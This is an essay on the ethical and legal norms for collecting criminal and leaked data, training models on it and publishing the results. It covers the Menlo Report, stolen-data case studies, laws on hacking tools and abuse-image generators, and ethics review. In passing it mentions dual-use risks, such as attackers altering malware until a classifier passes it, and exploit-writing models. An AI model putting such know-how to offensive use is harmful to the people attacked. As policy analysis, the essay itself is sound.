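# Norms for training and publishing models on malicious or criminal data

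## Hostile corpora and the principles used to judge research on them

To learn about attacks, security researchers collect and study malware, working exploit code, pages from dark-web markets and posts from criminal forums. They increasingly train machine-learning models on this material. A hostile corpus is a body of data made by or for attackers or abusers. The norms for training on such data and publishing the results come from sources including computer-crime and privacy law, university ethics boards, conference rules, data-sharing customs and the release policies of AI developers. Most of these norms address only one stage of a project.

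A university lab might want to train a language model on posts from a crime forum, where members trade stolen card numbers and teach each other fraud, to help analysts notice new scams early. The lab first has to decide whether to hold the posts at all, since they may contain victims' details or material that is illegal to possess. It then has to decide whether to train on them, what sort of model to train, and finally what to publish, which could include a paper, the posts or the model. Each decision has to be made separately, because the lab can have good reasons to hold data that it should never share, and it can train a model that it keeps on its own servers.

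### What the corpora contain

Malware collections hold malicious programs, mostly compiled. Antivirus companies and academics train detectors on them and sort samples into families that share code. Exploit code takes advantage of a specific software flaw. Defenders run it to check that a patch works, and they treat the patch as urgent once the code is public. Forum posts and dark-web pages (sites reached through anonymising software such as Tor) let analysts follow prices, spot sales of stolen data and see which tools are gaining buyers. Platforms use extremist and hateful text to train moderation systems, and social scientists use it to study recruitment.

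Leaked databases overlap with hostile corpora but raise a different problem. *Ethical issues in research using datasets of illicit origin* (Thomas, Pastrana and colleagues, 2017) defines such data by how it became available: someone exploited a vulnerability, the owner exposed it by accident, or a person with access leaked it. A hospital's stolen records are therefore of illicit origin but not hostile in content. Public forum posts that a lab copies may be hostile without being illicit in this sense, and a crime forum's hacked database is both.

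Hostile corpora also tend to contain a lot of victims' data. In 2008 Thorsten Holz and colleagues traced keyloggers, programs that record what a victim types, to the servers where thieves stored the stolen data. They found 33 gigabytes from 173,000 infected computers. Most of it belonged to victims, and it included passwords for 149,000 email accounts. The researchers eventually gave the data to AusCERT, an Australian incident-response organisation, which arranged for the victims to be told.

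### Classifiers and generative models

Language models usually learn in stages. In pretraining, a developer adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it better predicts hidden or upcoming words in a very large body of text. Fine-tuning continues the adjustment on a smaller set of examples chosen for a task, such as a few thousand forum posts that analysts have labelled by hand. Hostile text can enter at either stage. The developers of DarkBERT, a 2023 model, used dark-web pages for pretraining, while a lab with less computing power would more likely fine-tune an existing general model.

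A classifier assigns an input to one of a fixed set of labels. Given a forum post, it might return "sells stolen passwords" with a probability of 0.93. A generative model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. It can produce any text, including a convincing phishing email or a working exploit.

Malware classifiers and generative models invite different kinds of misuse. An attacker who obtains a classifier can keep altering a program until the classifier passes it as harmless. That is a real harm, but the attacker still has to supply the malware, which a generative model may produce. Publishing models so that others can check the results therefore carries fairly little risk for classifiers but potentially a lot for generators of attack code. Treating classifiers as cautiously as generators also does harm,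 since a lab that withholds a phishing detector mostly deprives defenders of it.

The types are not sharply separated. Many text classifiers consist of a pretrained language model with a small labelling layer on top. Anyone who downloads the whole model can remove that layer and fine-tune the rest for another purpose. Describing a model as only a classifier is therefore more reassuring when it runs as an online service that returns labels than when its parameters can be downloaded.

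### From botnets to the Menlo Report

The principles that security researchers cite most often predate generative language models by several years. They came out of disputes about botnets, networks of infected computers that criminals control remotely, usually without the owners' knowledge. By 2009 researchers could get inside these networks but had not agreed on what they should be allowed to do there. *Towards Community Standards for Ethical Behavior in Computer Security Research* (Dittrich, Bailey and Dietrich, 2009) reviewed 25 cases, many of them about botnets. One academic team had joined the Storm botnet and altered the spam passing through its machines to measure how many recipients went on to buy. Staff at the company TippingPoint had gained control of Kraken, a botnet of 400,000 computers, and then debated whether they could justify shutting it down. The BBC programme *Click* had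 bought the use of a botnet, left messages on the infected computers and disabled the bots, and a law firm objected that this probably broke British computer-misuse law. A group at the University of Washington had halted part of its research because it could not be sure that its own captive bots would do no harm.

Dittrich and colleagues saw that botnet research differs from medical research in whom it may help. Patients in a trial belong to the group that the results should help. In botnet research, the subjects are criminals and their tools, the infected machines belong to bystanders, and a publication may help criminals more than anybody else, since malware authors may learn a good deal from it. This difference bears directly on the crime-forum project.

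Computer scientists, lawyers and US officials began meeting in 2009 to write common guidance, alongside meetings of PREDICT, a Department of Homeland Security programme for sharing network data with researchers. Most of the final group were volunteers. They produced *The Menlo Report* (2012), with David Dittrich and Erin Kenneally as lead authors. Finn and Shilton interviewed eleven of the people involved for *Ethics governance development* (2023). The report took three principles from the Belmont Report, the 1979 US statement on research with human subjects, and added a fourth. It differed from US research rules mainly in whom it sought to protect. Those rules centre on the "human subject", a living person whom a researcher interacts with or holds identifiable private information about. The Menlo group asked more broadly whether a study could harm people, including people who are not its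 subjects. They proposed no means of enforcing their guidance.

### The four principles applied to the forum project

Respect for persons means treating people as entitled to decide for themselves, which normally requires informed consent. Forum members are unlikely to give it, and asking for it would change how they behave. The Menlo group accepted that studies of crime would often need waivers from an ethics board, the university body that reviews research before it starts. Under the US rules that *The Menlo Report* follows, a board can grant a waiver if the risk is minimal, the waiver does not damage subjects' rights or welfare, the research is impracticable without it, and subjects receive information afterwards where appropriate. The lab would have a case for a waiver covering the forum's members. A waiver would be harder to justify for the people whose card numbers appear in the posts,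 because they never joined the forum and the risk to them may be more than minimal. Removing their details before training would answer much of this objection. The Menlo group also wanted researchers to destroy risky records after a reasonable retention period, which is hard to do if the trained model has memorised some of them.

Beneficence requires the lab to assess probable harms and benefits to everyone affected, then reduce the harms and increase the benefits. The Menlo group listed malicious actors among the stakeholders because they read and use published research. The group accepted some risk. In its example, a researcher who runs live malware might accidentally infect other computers, and the ethics board should compare that danger with the infections and crashes that users meet every day. Likewise, the case against releasing the forum model depends on its marginal risk, the harm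 it adds to what criminals can already do with available data, tools and models. This risk may be small for a model that labels posts, but the lab would have to find out how large it is for one that writes fluent scam messages in several languages.

Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who gets the benefits. The Menlo group warned against choosing populations for convenience, which is a risk here because a lab will naturally start with the forum that is easiest to copy. If its members mostly write in one language, the classifier may learn to treat that community's ordinary slang as a sign of crime. Such mistakes can do grave harm. Thomas and colleagues cite the killings of suspected drug users and dealers outside any legal process in the Philippines in 2016 as a reason for care with data from online drug markets.

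The Menlo group added the principle of respect for law and public interest, which covers legal compliance, transparency and accountability. The lab would have to check, for instance, whether the forum contains indecent images of children, which many countries forbid anyone to possess, generally with no exemption for research. Transparency is a reason to publish the methods and results in full, but beneficence may be a reason to withhold some of them. The Menlo Report gives neither priority, so it helps least with the lab's third decision.

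The Department of Homeland Security has since archived the Menlo Report without issuing a replacement, as Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) note in *Ethics in Computer Security Research*. Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, still describe it as a major framework in use, and several leading conferences have pointed authors to it. Few papers mention it, however. Sri Ramulu and colleagues examined all 1,154 papers from four top security conferences in 2024 and found that only 36 named the report. They found no discussion of ethics in 839, although many of those were proofs or system designs with no obvious subjects. Some of the report's ideas appeared more often than its name. Balancing or reducing risks was discussed in 159 papers, informed consent was mentioned in 89 and compliance with the law in 56, while fairness came up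 in only 18.

### Weighing harms or respecting rights

Security researchers who discuss ethics mostly weigh harms against benefits. Philosophers call this consequentialist reasoning, which holds that the right act is the one with the best overall results. Deontological reasoning starts from duties and their corresponding rights, and in its strict form, better overall results do not excuse violating someone's rights. Kohno, Acar and Loh (2023) argue in *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems* that reviewers sometimes disagree about a paper because they are unknowingly using different frameworks. The paper illustrates the difference with cases in which the two frameworks give opposite answers.

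In one case close to the forum project, thieves break into a company that matches job applicants with employers and post all its data online, including the applications and the matching model. Many applicants ask for all copies to be deleted. A research group already has a copy, which it could use to test whether the system discriminates by race or gender and whether attackers could manipulate it. On the consequentialist analysis, the group should go ahead because the leak has already done its damage, the researchers will identify nobody, and far more people stand to gain from a fairer system than suffered from the theft. The rights-based analysis leads to the opposite conclusion. The applicants still have a right to privacy, and the researchers would have to keep a copy even after publication in case the company disputed their findings. Using the records for the sake of future applicants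 also treats the present ones merely as a means. Asking their permission would not solve this, because the researchers would need the stolen data to find them.

Kohno and colleagues simplified the case by stipulating that no applicant would lose a job if the bias were fixed. They also treated duties as absolute, leaving out the common view that a weightier duty can override a lesser one. They judged only the individual act and set aside rule utilitarianism, the view that people should follow the general rules that would produce the best results. That omission matters to anyone writing norms, because if labs routinely worked on stolen records, victims would have less hope of getting their data deleted, and thieves might gain a respectable audience. A consequentialist who counted those effects could reach nearly the same answer as a rights-based analysis.

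For the crime-forum lab, rights-based objections apply most strongly to holding the data and training on it, where victims' details are at stake, while consequentialist objections apply most strongly to release. The rights-based objections apply to a modest classifier as much as to a generator. A model trained only on exploit code that its writers chose to publish may involve nobody's private information and still be dangerous to release. People whom criminals attack with the model have rights too, but the lab cannot tell how much weight to give those rights without estimating how likely the attacks are.

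## When researchers may collect and keep criminal data

Whether the crime-forum lab may hold the posts depends largely on how it gets them. It could open an account and copy what any member can read, or it could download a database that somebody else stole from the forum. The database of one crime forum, nulled.io, leaked in 2016 with 536,064 user accounts and 800,593 private messages. A leak like that would give the lab much more data than it could copy itself, but the extra data includes messages sent to only one person.

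### How researchers have treated stolen data

Thomas and colleagues had used leaked databases from booters, services that knock a website or home connection offline for a fee, and wanted to know how other researchers justified using data of illicit origin. For their 2017 study, they started with papers they already knew, searched for more and followed references in both directions. They called the selection subjective and favoured papers that raised interesting ethical points. Their table lists 30 works on malware, passwords, leaked databases, classified documents and financial records. Two of these works discussed a dataset without using it.

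For each work, the team marked which of these areas of law applied, whether or not the authors had noticed: computer misuse, copyright, data privacy, terrorism, indecent images and national security. They recorded whether the authors had identified the people affected, named possible harms, applied safeguards, and considered fairness and the public interest. They also noted how the authors justified using the data, whether the paper had an ethics section and whether an ethics board had approved the work.

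Of the 28 works that used illicit data, 24 did not mention an ethics board. Two had approval, but only because they also involved surveys or other research with volunteers, and two reported exemptions. None had obtained consent from the people in the data. Twelve papers had an ethics section, but such sections are probably less common in the field as a whole, since the team had picked papers partly because they discussed ethics. The most common safeguard was a promise not to identify anyone, which takes little effort. Only four papers discussed controlled sharing, such as supplying data under a legal agreement. Authors were also more willing to describe the benefits of their work than its possible harms.

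Studies of leaked crime forums did worst. Thomas and colleagues found none that described safeguards for the data, and some researchers had put forum datasets back online with private information still in them. Researchers may have used safeguards without reporting them, but nobody outside the project can tell. The study by Thomas and colleagues has had some influence on practice. The University of Wolverhampton's *Toward Ethical Research Using Datasets of Illicit Origin* summarises it as guidance for the university's own researchers.

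### Testing the usual justifications

Researchers who use stolen data most often defend their work by saying the data is already public, and studies of leaked passwords rely heavily on this argument. Patrick Kelley and colleagues, who used two leaked password sets in 2012, argued that their research did not increase the harm to users because they made no further connection to real identities. The argument is fairly convincing for a bare list of passwords, although people put names and birthdays in them. It is less convincing when researchers add something to the data. Boustead and Herr (2020), in *Analyzing the Ethical Implications of Research Using Leaked Data*, ask ethics boards to consider whether cleaning or coding a leak would make it more available and so put people at further risk. They also endorse the view of a 2012 panel of security researchers that private data remains private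 after a thief posts it on a public website.

Training a model on leaked data can create serious new dangers, even if all the data is already online. Boustead and Herr give the example of an algorithm trained on leaked messages to recognise LGBTQ people from their writing. The forum lab would face a similar problem if its model learned to match writing styles, because the model could then connect a member's pseudonym to posts under a real name elsewhere.

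Whether it is acceptable to hold leaked data depends largely on what the holder does with it. The websites LeakedSource and Have I Been Pwned both held leaked passwords, and their data was equally public. LeakedSource sold passwords to anyone who paid, until police arrested its operators. Have I Been Pwned lets people check whether their details appear in a leak, but it never hands out passwords and reveals personal information only to someone who has shown that they control the email address.

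Another common argument is that defenders need the data because attackers already have it. Criminals build their guessing tools from leaked passwords, and administrators who study the same lists can set better password rules. Thomas and colleagues accept this reasoning if the research prevents or reduces harm without creating greater harm. The argument is stronger for holding the data than for publishing everything learned from it. For example, one team used leaked lists to test OMEN, a password-guessing algorithm that outperformed the best existing crackers and that attackers can also use.

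Withholding data has drawbacks too, as the Carna scan shows. In 2012 an anonymous person took control of 420,000 devices that still had their default passwords, used them to scan every address in the internet's older addressing system (IPv4), and published the results. Erwan Le Malécot and Daisuke Inoue looked only at the scan's traffic to a block of unused addresses that they monitored, then realised that the senders' addresses were a list of devices anyone could break into. They kept the list confidential until they could find an ethical way to handle it, and Thomas and colleagues could not discover whether they ever did. In 2016 criminals built the Mirai botnet by guessing passwords in the same way. The researchers were probably right not to publish the list, but attackers could find the devices without it, and the owners remained exposed.

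Some authors justify using data by noting that earlier papers used it. Thomas and colleagues call this a poor argument, because the earlier work may have been unethical or may have done something quite different. A case outside their study supports them. In 2015 two researchers published OkCupid dating profiles in a statistics-teaching journal, with the company's permission but with identifiable information left in. Waldek, Ballsun-Stanton and colleagues (2025) report in *Ethical Conundrums* that the information stayed there until 2021, when two other academics persuaded the authors to redact it. Anyone who cited that paper as a precedent before then would have been relying on a check that nobody had made. Earlier use does help researchers compare a new method with an old one on the same data.

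The best of the usual arguments for using criminal data is that no other source exists, but researchers often do have another source. When thieves published the whole of the crowdfunding site Patreon in 2015, Nathaniel Poor and Roei Davidson were already studying the site with data they had copied from its public pages. *The Ethics of Using Hacked Data* (2016), a Data & Society case study, describes why they decided against using the leak, although it would have filled gaps. They could get what they needed by continuing to copy public pages. They also could not reliably separate public from private material in the leak, and they feared making the crime look respectable. The argument fails for most uses of the Carna data too, because researchers could scan the internet legally and more accurately. CAIDA, an internet-measurement centre, found that some of the Carna results for web traffic were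 wrong. Researchers would have a good reason to use the Carna data only if they needed a picture of the internet in 2012.

Waldek and colleagues had a stronger case for using hacked data. They wanted to find out which online behaviour precedes far-right violence, and they used two datasets. One came from Iron March, a neo-fascist message board that went offline in 2017 and whose full database appeared online in 2019. It contained more than 1,500 accounts, and its users had taken few precautions against being watched. The other came from Gab, a lightly moderated social network, and includes over 40 million posts. The team argued that later extremists are more guarded, and that Gab now blocks automated copying and restricts it in its terms of service. They also valued the Gab data because they could compare private posts with public ones.

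That last point weakens the argument from uniqueness. Stolen data is often unique because it contains what people tried to keep private, so what makes it valuable for research also makes using it more intrusive. The forum lab should ask whether its question requires the private messages. If it wants to detect new scams advertised in open threads, it probably does not need them.

Even unique data may be unreliable. Boustead and Herr point out that leakers can withhold or alter records for their own purposes. A crime forum's database often comes from a rival forum or a disgruntled member, who may have planted messages to incriminate someone. A historian can compare different copies of one document, but a lab that trains on 800,000 messages cannot check each one. The lab should at least record where its copy came from and compare a sample with posts it collected itself.

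### Consent and approval

*Is it ethical to use hacked data in scientific research?* (Ienca and Vayena, 2021) treats research on hacked data as ethically problematic and allows exceptions only under six conditions. According to The Register's *Is it OK to use stolen data?* (2021), researchers should show that they could not have collected the data conventionally and that the work's social value clearly outweighs the harm. They should get explicit consent from identifiable people or, where that is impossible, proceed only if the risk is minimal and the benefit obvious. They should record where the data came from, explain how they protect the people in it, and submit the project to an ethics board.

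Thomas and colleagues did not presume against using the data. They complained that many authors had overlooked good justifications as well as harms. The two approaches may produce similar decisions, but they differ when there is little evidence. A lab that cannot say who will benefit from its classifier would have to stop under Ienca and Vayena's presumption, while under Thomas and colleagues' approach it would still have to weigh an unclear benefit against an unclear harm.

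Researchers disagree more about consent. Boustead and Herr agree with Ienca and Vayena that researchers should normally ask identifiable people for consent, but warn that asking may distress those who never knew about the leak. Waldek and colleagues concluded that asking would do more harm than not asking. They would have had to identify thousands of pseudonymous users. A letter might shame any who had since left extremism or draw them back, and other users might harass the researchers. The ethics committee at Victoria University in Australia accepted this argument and waived consent. In return, the team promised to replace usernames with codes before the analysis, to avoid quotations or else redact or paraphrase them, and to report threats to public safety to the police.

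This is one successful application, described by the applicants themselves, whom the committee's chair had advised before they submitted it. It still shows that a board can approve work on hacked extremist data when applicants answer specific objections. Not all of the safeguards would carry over to model training. Paraphrasing quotations protects people in a published article, but a lab would still have to clean its training text.

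Ienca, in ETH News' *We have to ask ourselves what to do with hacked data*, adds that a project must not put anyone at greater risk than the hack already did. Boustead and Herr similarly speak of minimal additional risk. Measuring only the added risk makes sense because a researcher cannot undo a theft. But the more damage a leak has done, the less risk a researcher seems to add and the easier the project becomes to approve, so the people who suffered most may get the least protection. That is a reason to keep a separate test of whether the lab needs their data at all.

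Ienca wants the law on human research to require board approval even when hacked data is publicly available. Boustead and Herr leave the board to decide whether US rules require a review, but urge it to hold one when in doubt. This difference matters in practice because many boards grant exemptions for public data.

### Reading, joining and buying

A lab can break the law while collecting criminal data even if it has settled the ethical questions. The US Department of Justice's *Legal Considerations when Gathering Online Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2020) is unusually specific about crime forums. It concerns private security practitioners who act for legitimate purposes, covers only federal criminal law, and does not have the force of law.

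The Department thinks someone who reads and copies openly posted messages without replying runs practically no risk of federal prosecution. Using a made-up identity is usually fine, but using a real person's is not. Logging in with stolen credentials or exploiting a flaw in the forum's server may violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law, even though the forum serves criminals. In 2020 the Department also thought that breaking a forum's access rules might raise legal problems, but the Supreme Court narrowed the Act the following year in *Van Buren v. United States*, which has probably reduced that risk.

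Taking part in a criminal forum is riskier than reading it. General questions add little risk, but a researcher who seems to be requesting a crime may be investigated or charged with solicitation. Some forums require newcomers to prove criminal intent before admitting them, for instance by supplying malware or stolen records. A researcher who provides useful material or technical advice may be aiding a crime. The Department advises organisations to write rules of engagement beforehand, keep records of what their staff do, and get to know the local FBI office so that investigators do not mistake researchers for criminals.

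Buying data is harder to justify. Federal prosecutors have not usually charged companies that bought back their own stolen records. But a buyer who finds other victims' records mixed in should set them aside at once, stop using them, and contact the police or the owner. A lab could hardly follow that advice and also train on a purchased dump, because the dump consists of other people's records. A buyer can also owe a civil penalty under US sanctions law for paying a sanctioned person, even without knowing who that person was. Buying malware without criminal intent is generally legal, except for some programs designed to intercept communications secretly.

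Downloading a free leak avoids paying for the data but can still raise legal questions. Ienca told ETH News that scientists may analyse hacked data that others have published, although some jurisdictions might treat a downloaded copy as stolen property. He knew of no scientist who had faced charges for it. Collecting data by exploiting a security flaw, however, has led to prosecution. In 2010 members of the group Goatse Security found that an AT&T web service revealed the email addresses of iPad owners. They collected 114,000 addresses and gave them to the news site Gawker without telling AT&T. One member was sentenced to 41 months in prison, though an appeals court later threw out the conviction because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong state. Thomas and colleagues judged the project unethical because the group took far more data than it needed to prove the flaw and shared the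 method before AT&T could fix it.

### Personal data and terrorist material

Privacy law applies for as long as the lab keeps the data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows researchers to reuse personal data collected for another purpose if they use safeguards such as encryption, replacing names with codes, and keeping only what they need. If they cannot contact the people concerned, they must protect those people's interests in other ways, including by publishing information about the project. The largest fines are €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Internet addresses can count as personal data, as can pseudonyms that someone could trace to a person. The regulation restricts data about criminal offences more tightly than ordinary personal data, which matters for posts in which members describe their frauds.

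Two labs in different countries may have different duties even if they hold the same forum data. Waldek and colleagues needed ethics approval because Australian law treats political opinions, religious beliefs and sexual orientation as sensitive, and the posts contained all three. They observe that researchers in the United States and Canada can often treat online data as public and avoid review. An international project would be wise to follow the stricter rule, since its members all handle the same files.

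Section 58 of the UK's Terrorism Act 2000 makes it a crime to collect or possess information likely to be useful to a terrorist, such as bomb-making instructions, without a reasonable excuse. Since 2019 the section has expressly recognised academic research as such an excuse. A lab that trains a moderation model on extremist manuals is therefore in a better legal position than when Thomas and colleagues wrote, but it must be able to show that research was the purpose, which is why they recommended board approval. UK law can also require people to report what they learn about planned attacks, so a lab cannot promise complete confidentiality to the people it studies.

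### Hacking-tool offences and model weights

Some laws apply to what a lab makes from its data. Under section 3A of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits an offence by making or supplying an "article" intending that someone use it to break into or disrupt computers. Supplying an article while believing that someone is likely to use it this way is also an offence, even if the supplier does not intend that use. An article includes any program or data in electronic form, so a model's weights, the parameters that its developer would publish, almost certainly qualify.

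These rules pose little risk to the forum lab if it builds a classifier, but more to a lab that trains a model to write working exploits. The second lab's defensive purpose is a good answer to a charge of intent, but releasing the weights publicly is a form of supply, and a prosecutor could ask what the lab believed would happen next. If its own tests had suggested that criminals would probably use the model, the test report would be evidence against it. A lab might therefore decide that it is safer not to test, which would be worse for everyone else. Prosecutors do have discretion, and under the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance they consider, among other things, whether the developer made the article solely for crime and whether it has substantial legitimate uses.

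A model that writes scam messages raises a separate issue under the Fraud Act 2006, which forbids making or supplying an article, including electronic data, knowing that it is designed for use in fraud. A lab could reply that it designed the model to produce training examples for a scam detector. That reply would be more credible if the lab kept the model private and released only the detector.

German law is narrower as written. Section 202c of the criminal code punishes people who prepare certain computer crimes by producing, obtaining or distributing programs whose purpose is to commit them. In 2009 the Federal Constitutional Court held that a dual-use program does not fall under the section merely because it is suitable for attacks. Its developer must have made it for a criminal purpose, and that purpose must be outwardly visible, for instance in the program's design or marketing. It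 is also less clear that the section covers model weights, since it applies to programs and weights are numbers that do nothing until other software runs them. Neither country's courts appear to have decided a case about model weights. A lab that documents a defensive purpose and advertises the model accordingly seems fairly safe in Germany. It seems somewhat less safe in Britain if it releases a capable attack model without restrictions.

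### Child sexual abuse material

The potential benefits of research carry very little weight when the data are sexual images of children, and bans on possessing them seldom exempt research. Thomas and colleagues argue that every further viewing of such an image counts as a further abuse of the child, so researchers cannot claim that a leak has already done its damage. The Department of Justice accordingly excluded forums that trade in this material from its guidance. English law allows a defendant to argue that he had a legitimate reason for possessing an indecent photograph, but in *Atkins v DPP* (2000) the courts rejected an academic's claim that he was doing research, and the judges advised scepticism towards such claims. English courts also treat deliberately downloading an image as "making" it, which the legitimate reason defence does not cover.

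A lab can acquire child abuse images without looking for them. LAION-5B, a dataset that the German non-profit LAION published in 2022, contained the web addresses and captions of more than five billion images. Developers used it to train image generators, including versions of Stable Diffusion. LAION did not distribute the images themselves, so anyone who wanted to train on them had to download them. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 3,226 entries that he suspected led to child abuse images, and outside organisations confirmed about a thousand of them. To avoid viewing the images, Thiel used a service that compares an image's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images. This method misses new images, and many of the links no longer worked by then, so the true number was probably higher.

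LAION withdrew the dataset at once. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links that matched lists from child-protection organisations. The new version protects people who download it now, but it does not delete images that developers had already downloaded or change models they had already trained. Fewer than one in a million entries were illegal, so even extensive sampling by hand would probably have missed them. A lab that copies a crime forum to study only its language can avoid the problem more simply by setting its software not to download images.

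UK law now covers the models too. Offenders have been adapting ordinary image generators by training them on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child. According to the UK government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds and removes such material, discovered a page of links to models that reproduced the likeness of 128 named victims. At the time, the law banned the images but not the models. Section 72 of the Act makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a thing "for use for creating" such images, with up to five years in prison. A "thing" includes programs and information in electronic form, so there is much less doubt that the offence covers model weights than there is under the older hacking laws.

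The offence depends on what somebody made or adapted the model for. It would not normally cover a general image generator whose developer unknowingly trained it on a few illegal pictures, although the pictures would remain illegal to keep. The intelligence agencies and the regulator Ofcom have defences, as do people who can prove that they acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime. A university lab might try to use the last defence, but it would have to prove its case in court after being charged.

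A developer who tests whether an image model will produce child sexual abuse images may create one, which is a crime. CARE's *Government to allow testing of AI systems to prevent child sexual abuse* (2025) gives this liability as the reason developers could not run such tests. In November 2025, the government proposed in *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* that ministers designate AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as authorised testers. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* became law on 29 April 2026 and lets the Secretary of State permit testing. A lab therefore needs permission even if it has a good purpose or its own ethics board's approval. In August 2026, the official text of the Act still listed the new offence of making or possessing a child sexual abuse image generator as not yet in force.

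## University ethics boards and conference review committees

A university ethics board is often the only outside body that could change or stop the crime-forum project before it begins. Whether the board examines the project depends largely on the definition of "human subjects". In the United States, a board must approve government-funded research on human subjects (people whom researchers interact with or hold identifiable private information about), and universities generally require the same for their other research.

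A university ethics board can rule that a study has no human subjects and is therefore outside its authority. It can also find that the study involves people but belongs to a low-risk category exempt from full review, such as some research on public records. In either case, nobody on the board has to examine how the lab will store its data or what it will publish. Outside the United States, review may be voluntary or depend on who funds the work, and some researchers have no board to ask.

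### How hostile data gets past the human-subjects test

Universities set up many ethics boards after scandals in medical research, where it was clear who the subjects were. A collection of malware does not look like information about anyone, so a lab can usually train a model on it without involving the board. Thomas and colleagues found that none of the malware source code studies in their survey mentioned ethics, the law or a board's permission. They pointed out that programming style can reveal who wrote a program, so even malware may be data about a person.

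The people most at risk from a model that writes malware are its future victims, who do not count as human subjects. Under US regulations, boards also should not count the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings among its risks. The regulators' example is an effect on public policy, but a board could reasonably conclude that misuse of a published model is outside its remit too.

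Research on leaked databases can escape ethics review even though the databases contain information about people. Mohammad Karami and colleagues studied booters, which are attack-for-hire services, using leaked databases from Asylum and LizardStresser and data copied from a third service, VDOS. They obtained an exemption on the grounds that the data had leaked publicly and contained no personally identifiable information. Thomas and colleagues doubted the second claim. Booter databases can hold customers' names, email addresses, password hashes and private messages, along with the internet addresses of the people they attacked.

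Karami's team used only the attack logs, payment records, price plans and user counts, which may explain the exemption. But the attack logs contain internet addresses, which can count as personal data in Germany, and the rest of the files still needed protection. In an earlier booter study, Karami's team had promised not to publish personal details unless they were already public. Another team, which studied databases from 15 booters, cited Karami's procedures to justify its work ethically.

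### The "hypocrite commits" study

The best-known failure of the human-subjects test involved the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. Anyone can propose a change to the kernel by email, and maintainers decide whether to accept it. Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota wanted to know whether an attacker could hide a security flaw in a minor fix. They called such fixes "hypocrite commits" (a commit is a recorded change to a program's code).

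Wu and Lu (2020) described their test in *Clarifications on the “hypocrite commit” work (FAQ)*. They used a program-analysis tool to find three places in the kernel where a flaw lacked only one condition, and they also found three real minor bugs. They wrote three patches, each under five lines, that appeared to fix the bugs but also supplied the missing conditions. If a maintainer replied that a patch looked good, Wu and Lu would immediately point out the flaw and send a correct version. None of the flawed patches entered the kernel.

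The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P), one of the four leading security conferences, accepted the paper for 2021. The programme committee later stated that the four reviewers' scores put the paper in the top 5% of submissions (IEEE S&P, 2021). One reviewer had briefly mentioned a possible ethical concern, but nobody pursued it. Since all four recommended acceptance, the committee did not discuss the paper at its meeting.

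People began to object in November 2020, when Wu and Lu posted the paper's abstract on Twitter. The two had not consulted their university's ethics board because they did not think they were studying people. The conference chairs asked them to do so, and the board agreed that they were not. Wu and Lu argued that they had examined a process rather than people's behaviour, had collected no personal information and had written to a community rather than to particular people. The conference then kept the paper in its programme. Their argument may be defensible under the US definition of human-subjects research, but it leaves out the time maintainers spent on sabotaged patches, which Wu and Lu themselves apologised for wasting.

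In April 2021 another project by the same group revived the dispute, and the whole programme committee investigated. It concluded that the authors had given their board too little detail about the experiment. It also thought a controlled experiment on a simulated project would have taught at least as much with far less potential for harm. The results were also weak. The authors had sent five patches from two anonymous accounts. One was unrelated to the study, and another was valid and entered the kernel. The maintainers did not accept the other three, but not necessarily because they had spotted the flaws.

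Wu and Lu (2021) withdrew the paper before the committee could vote on retracting it, and accepted in their withdrawal letter that they had studied the Linux community without appropriate consent or approval. According to the University of Minnesota's *An open letter to the Linux community* (2021), the researchers did not ask permission because the maintainers would then have looked out for the patches.

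IEEE S&P later called it a mistake to seek the board's ruling after the experiment. The board had also judged the project from the researchers' own description, which could easily happen with a hostile corpus too. If the forum lab describes its work as statistical analysis of public text, it may get the same quick exemption for a scam generator as for a scam detector. One researcher told Sri Ramulu and colleagues of seeing authors tell a board as little as possible to get an easy approval.

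### Boards with security expertise

Some boards include people who understand this kind of research. The University of Cambridge's board has computing specialists and aims to answer simple cases within five working days, according to Thomas and colleagues, who worked there. A researcher whom Sri Ramulu and colleagues interviewed described waits of about three months elsewhere as a common problem. Long waits give researchers a reason to avoid the board, especially if they expect nothing useful from it.

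A specialist can also ask better questions. Someone who has handled a booter database would doubt a claim that it contains no personal information, and would ask what the lab will do with the columns it does not need. If a lab says it will publish "a model", a specialist would ask whether the model only labels text or can also write it. However, Cambridge's five days are a target reported by its own staff, and nobody seems to have tested whether specialist boards make better decisions than ordinary ones on the same projects.

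A board without specialists can adopt the self-assessment questions on security research that Dennis Reidsma and colleagues published in 2023. These mainly concern disclosing vulnerabilities, so the board would have to add its own questions about training data and model release. Researchers who could avoid review still have a selfish reason to seek it, because approval may transfer some legal risk to the university or secure its legal help. But in nine of the 2024 papers that Sri Ramulu and colleagues examined, the researchers reported that they wanted a board's approval and had no access to a board.

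### How a conference reviews ethics

Security researchers publish much of their best work at four conferences: IEEE S&P, USENIX Security, the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS) and the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS). Hantke and colleagues studied how these conferences handle ethics. They analysed 99 calls for papers, the oldest from 1998, and interviewed ten junior researchers and ten senior ones, most of whom had chaired programme or ethics committees.

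In the 2000s, programme committees were small enough to discuss every submission in one room, and members could raise ethical concerns there. USENIX Security first mentioned ethics in its call for papers in 2013, in a single sentence, and the other three conferences had done so by 2017. IEEE S&P and USENIX Security set up research ethics committees in 2022. Interviewees linked this partly to the Minnesota affair and partly to the conferences' growth, which had made informal discussion impractical.

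The process usually begins when an ordinary reviewer flags a possible problem on the review form. One or two members of the research ethics committee then read the paper and question the authors through the submission website. They might ask the forum lab, for instance, whether it removed card numbers before training. After the authors reply, the committee recommends what to do, and the programme chairs decide. IEEE S&P had planned in 2021 to let its ethics committee reject papers itself, but committee chairs told Hantke and colleagues that these committees have no formal power to do so.

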